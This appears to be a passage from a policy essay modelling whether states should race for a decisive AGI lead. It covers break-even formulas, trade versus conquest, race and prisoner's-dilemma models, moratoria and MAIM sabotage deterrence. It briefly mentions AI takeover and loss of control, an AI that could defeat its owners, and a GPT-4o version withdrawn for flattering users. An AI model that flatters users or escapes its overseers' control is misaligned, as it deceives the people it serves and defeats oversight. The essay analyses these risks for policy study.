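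The price a leader can charge depends on the next best supplier. Suppose a factory would save $100 million a year with the leader's AI and $80 million with a rival's, which the rival sells at close to cost. The leader can charge only about $20 million more than the rival. If the leader pulls so far ahead that the rival's AI would save the factory just $10 million, the leader can charge $90 million more than the rival. Most of this extra revenue is a transfer from customers, so it adds to the leader's $W$ without making the world richer.

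Threatening to cut off customers could bring political concessions as well as money. But it also gives them a reason to find another supplier, as Chinese companies have done with chips. The threat therefore works best on countries that cannot build their own AI and have nobody else to buy it from.

Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expects nuclear weapons to keep limiting what a country can gain by force, even if AGI makes it enormously rich. He compares a conflict between conventional powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and one between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome may win even if it is much weaker, which helps explain why the United States cannot dominate North Korea.

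He may be wrong about what AGI could do to nuclear forces. But if he is right, the countries easiest to coerce are those without nuclear weapons, which include most of America's allies. An American lead would then be least useful against the nuclear-armed rivals usually cited to justify it.

Unowned resources do not have this problem, because nobody has to surrender them. If Davidson is right that space could make economic dominance permanent, $W$ could be far larger than anything a leader could extract from other countries on Earth. Achieving that dominance would take a much longer lead than the few months that separate today's best models.

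A leader would also be safe from anybody else's decisive lead, which may matter more to a government than income. But the government's own citizens may not be safer. *How to Make the Future Better*, an essay from Forethought, argues that even a democracy could become autocratic once it no longer needs people to work or fight. Fearon thinks that if AGI really gave its owner godlike powers, as the most extreme forecasts suggest, it would make little sense to race for it, because nobody could hold even their own government to account. A citizen might therefore put a much lower value on $W$ than the officials who would be in charge.

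### An invented example

Suppose the world economy will produce 1,000 units if the major powers trade, and one of them will get 25 per cent. If that power instead pursues a decisive lead, trade falls and technology spreads more slowly, so world output is only 600. It gets 90 per cent of that output if it succeeds and 20 per cent if it fails. These figures already include the costs of pursuit, $C$. The example sets $R$, the added risk of accident and war, at zero.

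Trading then gives the actor 250 units, winning gives it 540, and failing leaves it with 120. If twice as much output is twice as good, the break-even probability is

$$p^* = \frac{250 - 120}{540 - 120} = 31\%$$

Most people don't value wealth this way. An extra $10,000 means more to a poor household than to a rich one, and economists often represent this with a logarithm, so that every doubling is worth the same. The break-even probability is then

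$$p^* = \frac{\ln 250 - \ln 120}{\ln 540 - \ln 120} = 49\%$$

On this scale, pursuit is close to an even bet, because success would give the actor slightly more than twice what it would get from trading, and failure would leave it with slightly less than half.

An actor might instead care only about its share of world output. It gives up a 25 per cent share for a chance at 90 per cent, and falls to 20 per cent if it fails. It breaks even if its probability of success is 5/70, or about 7 per cent.

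The results also depend on how much damage pursuit does to the world economy:

| What the actor values | World output falls to 900 | Falls to 600 | Falls to 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its output | 11% | 31% | 90% |
| The logarithm of its output | 22% | 49% | 95% |
| Its share of world output | 7% | 7% | 7% |

The last row is the same throughout because an actor that cares only about its share doesn't mind how poor the world becomes. It would accept a one-in-ten chance of dominance even if winning left it hardly better off than trading, and losing left it with a quarter of what it would have from trading. An actor that cares about its own output would need to be almost certain of winning to accept the same payoffs.

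People who agree about every fact in the example can therefore disagree about whether to pursue a lead. A finance ministry that wants citizens to be well off should look at the second row. Military planners may look at the third, because an army's chances depend on the size of the enemy's army. Much of the disagreement about racing may come from this difference in aims, although both sides tend to argue about forecasts.

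The example leaves out Aschenbrenner's main worry, that somebody else will win. Suppose that if the actor only trades, a rival has a 30 per cent chance of getting a decisive lead and leaving the actor 5 per cent of 600 units, or 30. The expected value of trading falls from 250 to 184 units, and the break-even probability falls from 31 to 15 per cent. With logarithmic value, the break-even probability falls from 49 to 7 per cent, because a cautious actor is especially averse to ending up with only 30 units. An actor that cares only about its share should now pursue the lead even if it is sure to fail, because trading gives it an expected share of 19 per cent, less than it would keep after a failed attempt.

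This variation favours pursuit by assuming that even a failed attempt stops the rival from winning. If failure could also end in the rival's victory, $L$ would be lower and the break-even probabilities higher. That might happen if the attempt provokes the rival into racing harder.

### Would abundance make fighting pointless?

If AI makes the world vastly richer, countries might have less reason to fight over it. In his 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Eric Drexler imagined two parties that each own half of all resources. Suppose total resources grow by 50 per cent and one party takes 90 per cent of the new total. The other is left with 30 per cent of what it had before. But if resources grow a thousandfold, the party with only 10 per cent has 200 times what it started with.

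Drexler also used a logarithm to represent value. On that scale, a party that keeps its half share gains 6.9 from a thousandfold expansion, and taking 90 per cent instead adds only 0.6. Trying to take that much could start a conflict, so he concluded that the small gain isn't worth the risk and that each party should aim for a division the others consider reasonably fair. He called the range of outcomes in which everyone gains enormously "Paretotopia", after the Pareto improvement, a change that makes some people better off and nobody worse off.

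The argument needs one more assumption. With logarithmic utility, moving from 50 to 90 per cent of the total is worth the same 0.6 whether the total is one unit or a million, so the size of the total doesn't matter if a fight can only change how the parties divide it. An actor that would get half by sharing, 90 per cent by winning and 10 per cent by losing needs a 73 per cent chance of winning for fighting to be worth as much as sharing, however rich the world is.

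Abundance gives an actor less reason to fight if fighting could destroy that abundance. Suppose a failed attempt to win leaves the actor with only what it has today. The attempt is then worthwhile only with a 41 per cent chance of success if sharing would bring 50 per cent growth, and a 92 per cent chance if sharing would bring thousandfold growth. Drexler's conclusion therefore holds if a failed attempt could end the boom, for example through war, but is much weaker if the loser would still share in it.

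He also said in his talk that people object to others having many resources because the owners tend to use them at other people's expense. He hoped AI could help build defences so effective, and so plainly useless for attack, that nobody would need to fear a richer neighbour. Without such defences, a country may want a larger share of resources for safety, even when it has all the goods it could want.

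The prospect of abundance also has to persuade people before the boom starts. The 2024 written version of *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* says this prospect can change incentives if people understand it in advance. Officials who expect ordinary growth of 2 or 3 per cent a year will still see the future as a contest over a nearly fixed total. Drexler wanted researchers to work out agreements early, so that governments would have something to adopt once events discredited their old assumptions.

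### Does conquest pay?

In *The Great Illusion* (1910), the British journalist Norman Angell argued that conquest could no longer make an industrial country richer. The conquered country's wealth would consist largely of credit, contracts and commercial trust, which an invader could destroy but not carry home. If a German army looted the Bank of England, the resulting panic would also ruin German merchants and banks that did business with London. The outbreak of the First World War four years later didn't refute Angell, because he had argued that war was unprofitable, not impossible.

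Better evidence against Angell comes from what happened after invasions. In *Does Conquest Pay?*, Liberman (1996) studied the German occupations of the two world wars, the Franco-Belgian occupation of the Ruhr in 1923–24, Japan's empire and Soviet control of Eastern Europe. He found that ruthless occupiers could make industrial societies work for them. Economic development even helped, because it gave occupiers more ways to apply pressure and the population more reasons to collaborate. He estimated, conservatively in his view, that a conquered country was worth half as much economically as a committed ally.

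France's payments to Germany during the occupation of 1940–44 were among the largest recorded transfers from one country to another, according to *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II*. The paper estimates that they cost France the equivalent of a 16 per cent cut in consumption for 20 years, not counting the workers Germany conscripted.

But these findings concern what an occupier can extract after taking control. Times Higher Education's *Vassals can be good for you*, a review of the book, calls Liberman's yes "firm but heavily qualified", because he claims only that invaders can exploit an industrial economy. The French payments helped finance a war that Germany lost, so they hardly show that the war was profitable. In terms of the break-even formula, Liberman gives good evidence that $W$ can include large income from conquered countries, but he does not show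 that $W$ exceeds $T$ once the cost of the attempt is counted.

In his account, conquest yielded little when the occupier lacked the will to be brutal, put other political goals first, took over an undeveloped country, or didn't stay long enough. A democratic government might lack that will to be brutal, which would lower its $W$ compared with a dictatorship's.

The political scientist Stephen Brooks, in *Producing Security* (2005), argued that conquest has become less rewarding because multinational companies now spread production across many countries. An invader that captures a factory gets one stage of production and may lose access to the others. For example, an army that captured TSMC's chip plants in Taiwan would still need spare parts and engineers from ASML in the Netherlands, along with materials and software from elsewhere.

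Most of Liberman's cases come from an era when a country could make far more of its own goods, so Brooks's argument limits how far they apply today. But Brooks's argument would be weaker if AI helped the leading country make everything at home. A state that builds duplicate supply chains to protect itself from embargoes also becomes better able to profit from conquest.

Trade barriers have a similar effect in Liberman's account, which is consistent with the security dilemma that Mayer and colleagues found in decoupling. Decoupling lowers $T$, so it could make conquest more attractive even if neither side's army improved.

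### When the stronger side prefers to trade

A decisive lead would also let the leader take things from others without occupying them. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models a powerful party that does not care about a weaker one and can trade with it or steal from it. The parties are a superintelligent AI and humanity, but most of the model applies to any two parties of very unequal strength, including states.

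In Thompson's first case, the weaker side can still punish theft, but it will do so only if it would lose less by punishing the theft than by tolerating it. Suppose a country would lose 20 units from a theft and 15 from an embargo on its minerals. Its threat of an embargo is then credible, and the stronger side does better by trading. If the country would lose 25 from the embargo, the stronger side can ignore the threat.

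He then supposes that the stronger side is immune to punishment but has a rival of equal strength. It can still take what it likes, but if it takes too much, people will move their production to the rival's territory. Competition therefore limits how much each takes. A second AI power could protect a small country in the same way, since a customer of one could switch to the other, but a decisive lead would remove that choice.

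Even without any rival, the stronger side may hold back. If it takes everything this year, people will have less reason and less capacity to produce next year. Let $G$ be what it gets by taking everything now, $g$ what it can take in each later year after doing so, and $M$ what it would get every year from a moderate tax. Thompson's condition for preferring the tax is

$$\delta \geq \frac{G - M}{G - g}$$

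where $\delta$ measures patience, as the value of a unit next year compared with a unit now. Suppose $G$ is 100, $M$ is 40 and $g$ is 10. The stronger side will choose the tax if a unit next year is worth at least two-thirds as much to it as a unit today. Thompson expects an AI that could live indefinitely to be very patient. A dictator who fears a coup, or a government that expects its lead to last six months, might not be.

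This is only mildly reassuring for the weaker side, which pays a tax and gets nothing in return. It suggests that a country that lost to a patient rival would usually keep something. But it also raises $W$, because in this case the stronger side always prefers taxing to paying a fair price.

In Thompson's last, more hopeful case, the stronger side has only one chance to take anything, so it has no reason to think about next year's tax. The weaker side responds by producing just enough to live on. The stronger side can't take goods that don't exist yet, so it has to pay in advance to get more, and it will do so if it is patient enough to wait for delivery.

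### What happens when machines can do the work

All of Thompson's cases without punishment rely on the stronger side wanting something the weaker side produces. AI could undermine this assumption. The United States could probably defeat Mexico's army, but much of the Mexican economy's value comes from the work of Mexicans. They would work less willingly under occupation, and the United States would lose a trading partner. If AI and robots could do the same work for less, an occupier could bring its own machines and keep the land, minerals and factories.

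In the example using Thompson's formula, taking everything reduced later income to 10 because people stopped producing. If machines could take over the work, later income might be 50 instead. The stronger side would then get more every year from taking everything than from the tax of 40, so it would not choose the tax however patient it was. Workers would also gain nothing by threatening to stop work.

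Thompson replies that people would still have a comparative advantage. Even an AI that is better at everything might prefer to leave mining to humans while it works on harder problems, just as the leader in the earlier example bought machines from a less productive follower. This is a reason to think human work might still have some value, but not that it would be worth more than the land, energy and materials people use, which is the comparison the stronger side would make.

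This is a serious objection to relying on trade for safety in the long run, but it applies only after machines can replace nearly all work. Until then, the leader gains more by trading with foreign factories and skilled workers than by seizing them. Even after that point, countries that can retaliate keep Thompson's first form of protection. The objection is most worrying for countries with valuable resources, no nuclear weapons and few allies.

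### Relative gains, promises and the future of trade

A state may also refuse a profitable deal because its rival would gain more. For example, it might reject a trade agreement that would bring it $10 billion and its rival $30 billion. The political scientist Robert Powell showed in 1991 that this can be reasonable even for a state that cares only about its own wealth. In his model, two states first decide how far to cooperate, and the one that gains more can then attack the other. They can cooperate if fighting costs so much that neither expects an attack. If fighting costs little, the rival could use its extra $20 billion to wage a war that costs the first country far more than $10 billion.

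Powell's model explains when a state should behave as though it cared about its share of the gains. If Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, war between major powers will remain so destructive that they can mostly ignore relative gains. But AI could make attacks that carry less risk for the attacker more attractive, such as sabotage over computer networks or deniable drone strikes. A state might then care about its share where it is vulnerable to such attacks, while trading freely in medicines and cars.

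Both sides might prefer an agreement to share the benefits, such as the one Aschenbrenner proposes for after an American victory. Fearon's 1995 article "Rationalist Explanations for War" explains why such promises may fail. Suppose a rival has 40 units today and would keep 30 if it fought now, but the leader will soon be strong enough to cut it to 10. The leader promises to leave it with 40, but nothing will force the leader to keep its word once it has that strength. A rival that expects the leader to break the promise will fight now to keep 30 rather than be left with 10, even though both sides would be better off with a promise the leader could not break.

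This is a problem for any plan to win first and be generous later. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* proposes finding ways for the United States to commit credibly to sharing the benefits and respecting other countries' sovereignty, so that they feel less need to race. It also suggests developing AGI through a multinational project, or giving other democracies a larger role in making chips. Those two measures seem more likely to work than a promise alone, because they leave other countries with something the leader needs. But they also make a decisive lead harder to get, so a government that wants one has a reason to avoid them.

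Another partial remedy, suggested by Thompson's model, is for the leader to transfer money, computing power or technology now, so that its rival doesn't have to trust it to provide those benefits later. But these transfers may help the rival catch up enough to resist the leader, which a decisive lead is supposed to prevent.

In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), the political scientist Dale Copeland argued that states that depend on trade tend to be peaceful when they expect it to continue, but may become aggressive when they expect to lose it. Japan got most of its oil from the United States until the US government cut off supplies in 1941. Copeland sees the loss of that trade as an important reason Japan went to war.

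Whether trading is better than breaking away can depend on how long trade is expected to last, even when the goods, prices and yearly profits are the same. Suppose trade is worth 10 units a year and breaking away would bring a single gain of 50. If trade has a 10 per cent chance of ending each year, it should last ten years on average and bring 100 units, so trading is better. If the yearly chance is 50 per cent, it should last two years on average and bring only 20 units, so breaking away is better.

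The truces over chips and rare earths last for months at a time, so they are a poor basis for expecting decades of trade. Each new restriction lowers the value both countries should put on $T$, even for goods it doesn't cover. A government that restricts trade to gain a lead may therefore find that the case for pursuing one looks stronger a year later, partly because its own policy has made the alternative worse.

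## How rivals respond, and the risks a race adds

In the invented example, an actor that cared about its own output needed a 31 per cent chance of success to make pursuit worthwhile. That calculation left out $R$, the added risk of accident and war. Suppose pursuit adds a 10 per cent chance of losing everything, whether to an AI system that escapes control or in a war. The actor then gets its 540 units for winning or 120 for failing only nine times out of ten, and pursuit breaks even when

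$$0.9\,[540p + 120(1-p)] = 250$$

which gives a break-even probability of 38 per cent. $R$ is then worth about 28 units.

The added risk of disaster raises the chance of success an actor needs before trying is worthwhile. For an actor that cares only about its share of world output, that chance rises from 7 to 11 per cent. The risk matters far more to a cautious actor, which values every doubling of output equally. If the disaster would leave it with a single unit of output, the chance it needs rises from 49 to 90 per cent. Once the added risk passes about 12 per cent, the cautious actor should not try even if it is sure to win.

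If a rival's programme would create the same 10 per cent risk anyway, pursuit adds nothing to $R$. Trading is then worth 225 units instead of 250, and the break-even probability returns to 31 per cent. Much of the argument about racing therefore concerns how far one side's choice changes what the other side does.

### Why haste causes accidents

Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that competition already makes AI developers cut corners. In 2025 outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks with a new model before its release, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Brundage accepts that better-organised testing explains part of the change. But companies also kept releasing models with faults they could easily have found. OpenAI, for example, withdrew a version of GPT-4o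 because it flattered users so much. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did. This is good evidence that competition weakens precautions, though we can't infer from it how likely a catastrophe is.

Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If a race doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before a more capable one replaces it (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). Tests for dangerous behaviour are also less useful if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a model fails them. Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers learn most from the most capable systems, so slower progress in AI would slow their work too. That may be true of technical research, but laws and treaties also take time, and better AI does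 little to speed them up.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled the pressure to cut corners on safety in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team values its own safe win at 1 and a rival's safe win at $1-e$, where $e$ measures how hostile the teams are to each other. Every team values a disaster at 0.

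Suppose both teams can see that one is ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the follower can accept defeat, which is worth $(1-e)s$ to it, or win by cutting its own safety to just below $s-\Delta$. It will accept defeat only if

$$s \leq \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

so the leader can't afford more safety than that. With a lead of 0.2 and $e$ at 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If the loser would get nothing ($e=1$), the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. When the teams are level, neither can afford any safety at all.

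These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured how much a given precaution slows development. The model also overstates the appeal of recklessness, because in it a disaster is never worse than losing to a complete enemy. But it explains why a race is most dangerous when the rivals are close and hostile.

### When racing is each side's best reply

Countries may race even when they understand the danger. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives up some precautions. Exactly one country will develop AGI and get a payoff of $A$, while the other will get a smaller payoff of $B$ from adopting it afterwards.

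If both countries make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls below one half, to $x$. Both countries also lose $c$ if at least one of them accelerates, which represents the danger of misuse, loss of control or war. These symbols are separate from those in the break-even formula, and $c$ is closer in meaning to that formula's $R$ than to its $C$.

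Suppose $A$ is 100, $B$ is 40 and $x$ is 25 per cent. A country's expected payoffs are then:

| Shared cost | Its own choice | Rival stays at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c = 10$ | Baseline | 70 | 45 |
| | Accelerate | 75 | 60 |
| $c = 20$ | Baseline | 70 | 35 |
| | Accelerate | 65 | 50 |

When the shared cost is 10, accelerating is better whatever the rival does, so both countries accelerate and get 60. Both would have got 70 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best choice leads to a result that both dislike. It arises whenever

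$$(0.5-x)(A-B) > c$$

The left side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating alone, which is 15 in this example.

When the shared cost is 20, a country whose rival holds back does better by holding back too. Mutual restraint is then stable, but so is a mutual race, because accelerating is still the best reply to a rival that accelerates. Game theorists call this a coordination game. Both countries prefer mutual restraint, but each needs some assurance that the other will hold back.

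A mutual race is always stable in this model because a second racer adds no risk. Abraham and colleagues mention changing this assumption as a possible extension, and doing so could make a mutual race unstable. If the shared cost were 20 with one racer and 40 with two, a country that knew its rival was racing would get 30 from joining and 35 from staying out, so it would do better to stay out.

Under this condition, trade also weakens the incentive to race. If the second country could buy most of the benefits of AGI, so that $B$ was 80 instead of 40, accelerating alone would bring an expected gain of only 5. Even the lower shared cost of 10 would then make restraint stable. A leader that hoards its technology lowers $B$ and gives its rival a stronger reason to race.

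### What repeated play changes

Countries can also revise their policies from year to year, and a country that breaks an agreement may face a rival that races from then on. In most repeated games, this threat can keep players cooperating if they care enough about the future. AGI is different because the game ends when somebody develops it. Abraham and colleagues therefore give AGI a fixed chance of arriving in each round and let countries earn ordinary returns on AI until then.

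Suppose the shared cost is 10, as in the prisoner's dilemma above. Each round without AGI brings a country 10 units, or 15 if it is the only one accelerating. If either country accelerates, both will do so in every later round. With a 20 per cent chance of AGI in each round, keeping the agreement is worth 110 units and breaking it 107, so restraint is stable. With an 80 per cent chance, keeping it is worth 72.5 and breaking it 75.5. Governments will therefore find restraint harder to sustain if they wait until AGI seems close. The threat of punishment works only if each country can tell when its rival has broken the agreement.

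In the first model in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), the United States and China would get the most economic growth by cooperating, but they end up sabotaging each other. Repeated play makes the competition worse, as do the prospect of "wonder weapons" and the option of striking first. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control. Even then, the two countries cooperate mainly by keeping the technology away from others.

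### When a moratorium is in a country's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, look for the point at which a selfish country would rather pause. They use $W$ and $C$ differently from the break-even formula. Here $W$ is the winner's advantage, from 0 if losing safely is as good as winning to 1 if the winner takes everything. $C$ is the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.

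A country that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system. A country that pauses to make its system safe avoids this risk and may still win, but its chances are poor if the rival races. For two equally capable countries, with $W$ at 1 and little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, racing while the rival pauses raises a country's chance of a safe win from 50 to 69.5 per cent but creates a 12 per cent chance of catastrophe. Racing is then worth the risk for that country unless a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good.

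If the rival races, pausing cuts the country's chance of a safe win from 42.5 to 18 per cent. It reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 15 to 12 per cent, because the reckless rival will probably win. To make pausing worthwhile, a catastrophe has to be 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good. Both thresholds fall if winning matters less or if the countries are less sure what superintelligence requires:

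| Winner's advantage $W$ | Uncertainty | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low (0.1) | $C$ above 1.6 | $C$ above 8.9 |
| 0.7 | Low (0.1) | $C$ above 0.8 | $C$ above 5.9 |
| 1 | Moderate (0.2) | $C$ above 0.8 | $C$ above 2.2 |

Between the two thresholds in each row, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable. Above the higher threshold, each country should stop regardless of what the other does.

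Suppose one country is far enough ahead to have an 88 per cent chance of winning when both take the same precautions. With $W$ at 1 and low uncertainty, the leader should pause once $C$ passes 1.4, even if its rival keeps racing. The laggard should keep racing until $C$ reaches 3.6, even if the leader pauses, because rushing gives it the best chance of catching up. If the United States is ahead, China may therefore be harder to persuade to pause, even if both governments judge the danger to be the same.

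Most people would say that human extinction is far more than nine times as bad as losing a technological race. But with $W$ at 1, a government that thinks defeat is no better than extinction has a $C$ of zero and will race. The case for racing therefore depends mostly on fear of a rival's victory.

The model assumes that a pause removes all the danger, and this one assumption favours a moratorium. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 per cent on surveys in which 38 to 51 per cent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes such as permanent loss of control. Those answers are about advanced AI in general, so they don't show how much of the risk a pause would remove. If some risk remained, $C$ would have to be higher to justify a pause.

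### Do the reasons for racing count against it?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the two usual premises of the case for racing and argues that they make a race self-defeating. One premise is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. The other is that governments understand this, act rationally and care most about survival.

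If both premises are true, China would see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its existence and would have good reason to stop it. Katzke and Futerman see three ways the United States might avoid this:

- China might not understand what superintelligence could do. But then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to race against it.
- The project might stay secret. This is unlikely when it needs huge data centres, a great deal of electricity and many well-known researchers.
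- China might expect to win. It would then have to be close behind, so the American project would have no time to spare for safety.

China could erase the American lead by stealing the research, but preventing that theft would give China more reason to attack.

Losing control of an AI system would be more dangerous if the system could defeat every foreign army, because it could also defeat its owner's. To get that far ahead before anyone could react, the system would have to improve very quickly, leaving little time to develop ways of controlling it. Even if it obeyed its owners, it would threaten democracy at home, as Amadori and colleagues also warned.

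This argument is strong against racing for a sudden military advantage but weaker against pursuing a decisive economic one, because the leader's income may pull ahead slowly, as it did in many of Sytsma's simulations. A rival might not see that as a reason for war until it was too late. Katzke and Futerman reply that rivals would see a gradual advantage coming and could copy much of the technology in the meantime. But rivals who saw the trend might still not agree to risk a war over it.

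Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue more broadly that racing is more dangerous than its supporters admit, that winning may bring less than they expect, and that countries have better options.

They describe five routes to catastrophe: takeover by AI with the wrong goals, deliberate misuse, preventive war, a series of disruptions that overwhelms society, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Learning to make AI do what its makers intend would deal only with the first. Small risks can add up. Five independent risks of 2 per cent each make a combined risk of 9.6 per cent, close to the 10 per cent in the invented example.

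On the benefits, they doubt that any single step in AI ability would let a country dominate a rival one step behind. A country might need to be many steps ahead, and its rivals could steal its models or sabotage its data centres before it gained that lead. This fits the measured leads, which are only a few months long. But if a decisive lead is unlikely, rivals also have less reason to start a preventive war, so the doubts about the benefits weaken the argument about danger.

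They prefer deterrence and cooperation, which could include shared safety rules, joint safety research and ways to check that others comply. This is the least developed part of their case, because they don't estimate how likely governments are to cooperate.

### If the rival will race regardless

The usual reply to all these arguments is that the other side will race anyway. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this reasoning with an example. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers equally bad whether or not China keeps control. The United States will then go ahead. But the example leaves out war, and if going ahead also brought an 11 per cent chance of an equally ruinous war, the two options would be about equally bad.

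Katzke and Futerman think the two countries really face a trust dilemma, their name for a coordination game in which each would hold back if it trusted the other to do so. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country and a mutual race 1. A country that races alone gets 2, and the one that held back gets nothing. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it sees more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will too. Other payoffs require much more trust:

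| Payoffs | Chance of the rival's restraint at which holding back breaks even |
|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman | 11% |
| Roussel and colleagues, equal countries with $W=1$, low uncertainty and $C=5$ | 20% |
| Abraham and colleagues, the example above with $c=20$ | 75% |
| Roussel and colleagues, the same countries with $C=2$ | 79% |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | 100% |

The last row raises a problem for Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. In their table, mutual restraint and racing alone are both worth 3, a mutual race is worth 1, and holding back alone is worth 0. With these payoffs, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if there is any chance that the rival will race. They say that only the order of the payoffs matters, and they also expect cooperation to bring extra benefits. If those benefits raised mutual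 restraint from 3 to 4, the required chance that the rival holds back would fall to 50 per cent.

Whether countries can build that trust depends on what they can check. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from ordinary AI because it would need the very largest data centres. That was easier to believe in 2024 than it is now, when companies are building enormous data centres for paying customers. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, are more pessimistic about inspections. They argue that civilian and military AI are so alike, and so widely used, that thorough inspections would expose commercial and military secrets.

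Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no rival is certain to race to AGI, and that a country's own behaviour influences whether a rival does. In 2025, they did not think a race had started, since governments were investing little in the most advanced AI and many leading models were open. They feared that a country that raced because it expected China to race could cause China to do so. They don't say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race.

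In the prisoner's dilemma above, accelerating is always better if the rival's choice is fixed, but restraint can be better if it makes the rival less likely to accelerate. Suppose the rival is 90 per cent likely to accelerate if it sees the country accelerating and 30 per cent likely if it sees restraint. Accelerating is then worth 61.5 on average and restraint 62.5. If the rival were instead 50 per cent likely to accelerate after seeing restraint, restraint would be worth 57.5 and accelerating would be better.

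*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes the opposite extreme, in which a country that waits does nothing to make a disaster less likely. It will then deploy AGI at the same point however terrible the disaster would be. The paper contrasts this with a nuclear first strike, which is worth launching only if the gain from success exceeds

$$V^* = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

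where $\pi$ is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons, $D$ is the damage from retaliation and $I$ is the cost of the strike itself. If $\pi$ is one half and $I$ is 10, doubling $D$ from 1,000 to 2,000 raises the necessary gain from 1,020 to 2,020. The fear of retaliation therefore restrains a nuclear power, while the fear of an AI disaster would not restrain a country that thought the disaster was out of its hands.

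This is probably the best defence of the claim that a country should race because its rival will. But it holds only if the country's restraint would not affect the rival and its own haste would add no danger, and both are doubtful. If both projects hurry, both can have accidents, unless the race ends when the first one succeeds.

In the invented example, a 30 per cent chance that a rival would win lowered the break-even probability from 31 to 15 per cent, and the added 10 per cent risk of disaster raises it to 20 per cent. If the actor's restraint also cut the rival's chance of winning from 30 to 10 per cent, the break-even probability would be 32 per cent. Fear of losing is therefore a good reason to race only if restraint would do little to reduce the rival's chance of winning.

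### Why a rival might attack first

A country that expects to become permanently inferior may try to stop the leader while it still can. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals would have two reasons to disrupt a bid for dominance. If the leader lost control of its AI, everyone would be in danger, and if it kept control, its rivals would be at its mercy. The paper notes that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States decided against it, which suggests that even a frightened government may hold back.

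The rival in the earlier example has 40 units and would be left with 10 if the leader gained a decisive lead. If it sees only a 40 per cent chance of that and does nothing, it can expect 28 units. Sabotage would use up 5 units and cut the leader's chance to 10 per cent, leaving the rival with an expected 32. The rival should therefore sabotage the leader unless it sees more than about a 15 per cent chance that doing so will start a war that leaves it with only 5 units. It would accept a greater risk of war if it thought the leader was more likely to win.

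Hendrycks and colleagues think this danger could keep the peace. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Each power would not try to dominate because it would expect the others to sabotage the attempt, through anything from cyberattacks on model training to missile strikes on data centres. To make this deterrence more stable, they propose building data centres far from cities, letting rivals see what happens inside them, and making clear in advance how each side would escalate.

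If they are right, MAIM lowers $p$. In the original example, a project with a 45 per cent chance of success looks worthwhile. If rivals have a one-in-three chance of stopping it, its chance of success falls to 30 per cent, just below the break-even probability before counting the risk of war.

IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates the prediction that MAIM will stop the United States from the claim that governments should want it to. The prediction holds only if China is willing to attack and the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that the threat isn't credible because neither country could do much damage to the other's AI industry without nuclear weapons.

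Sabotage also can't stop progress in software or chip design, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe, so it would probably only delay AI. If data centres became very hard to hack, missiles might be the only threat left. A government could then bomb the wrong site because it misjudged what was inside.

Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, points out in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that a government that fears a rival will start a war only if it also decides that attacking is better than living with the threat. The American AI industry is so large and spread out that crippling it with missiles would take a major attack, which could bring nuclear retaliation. Smaller attacks, such as hacking, sabotage or the murder of researchers, are harder to deter because they may require few resources and the victim may never find out who did it. A threat to respond in kind might not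 work either, because a country that is losing the race might gladly give up its own AI programme to destroy the leader's.

Mueller also thinks China might not want to attack, because it could let the Americans reach AGI first, steal the results and put them to better use. In that case, sabotage would destroy the research it hoped to copy. Russia might have less reason to wait. According to TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Vladimir Putin has little chance of getting the technology first and would not stand by while the United States gained a monopoly on power.

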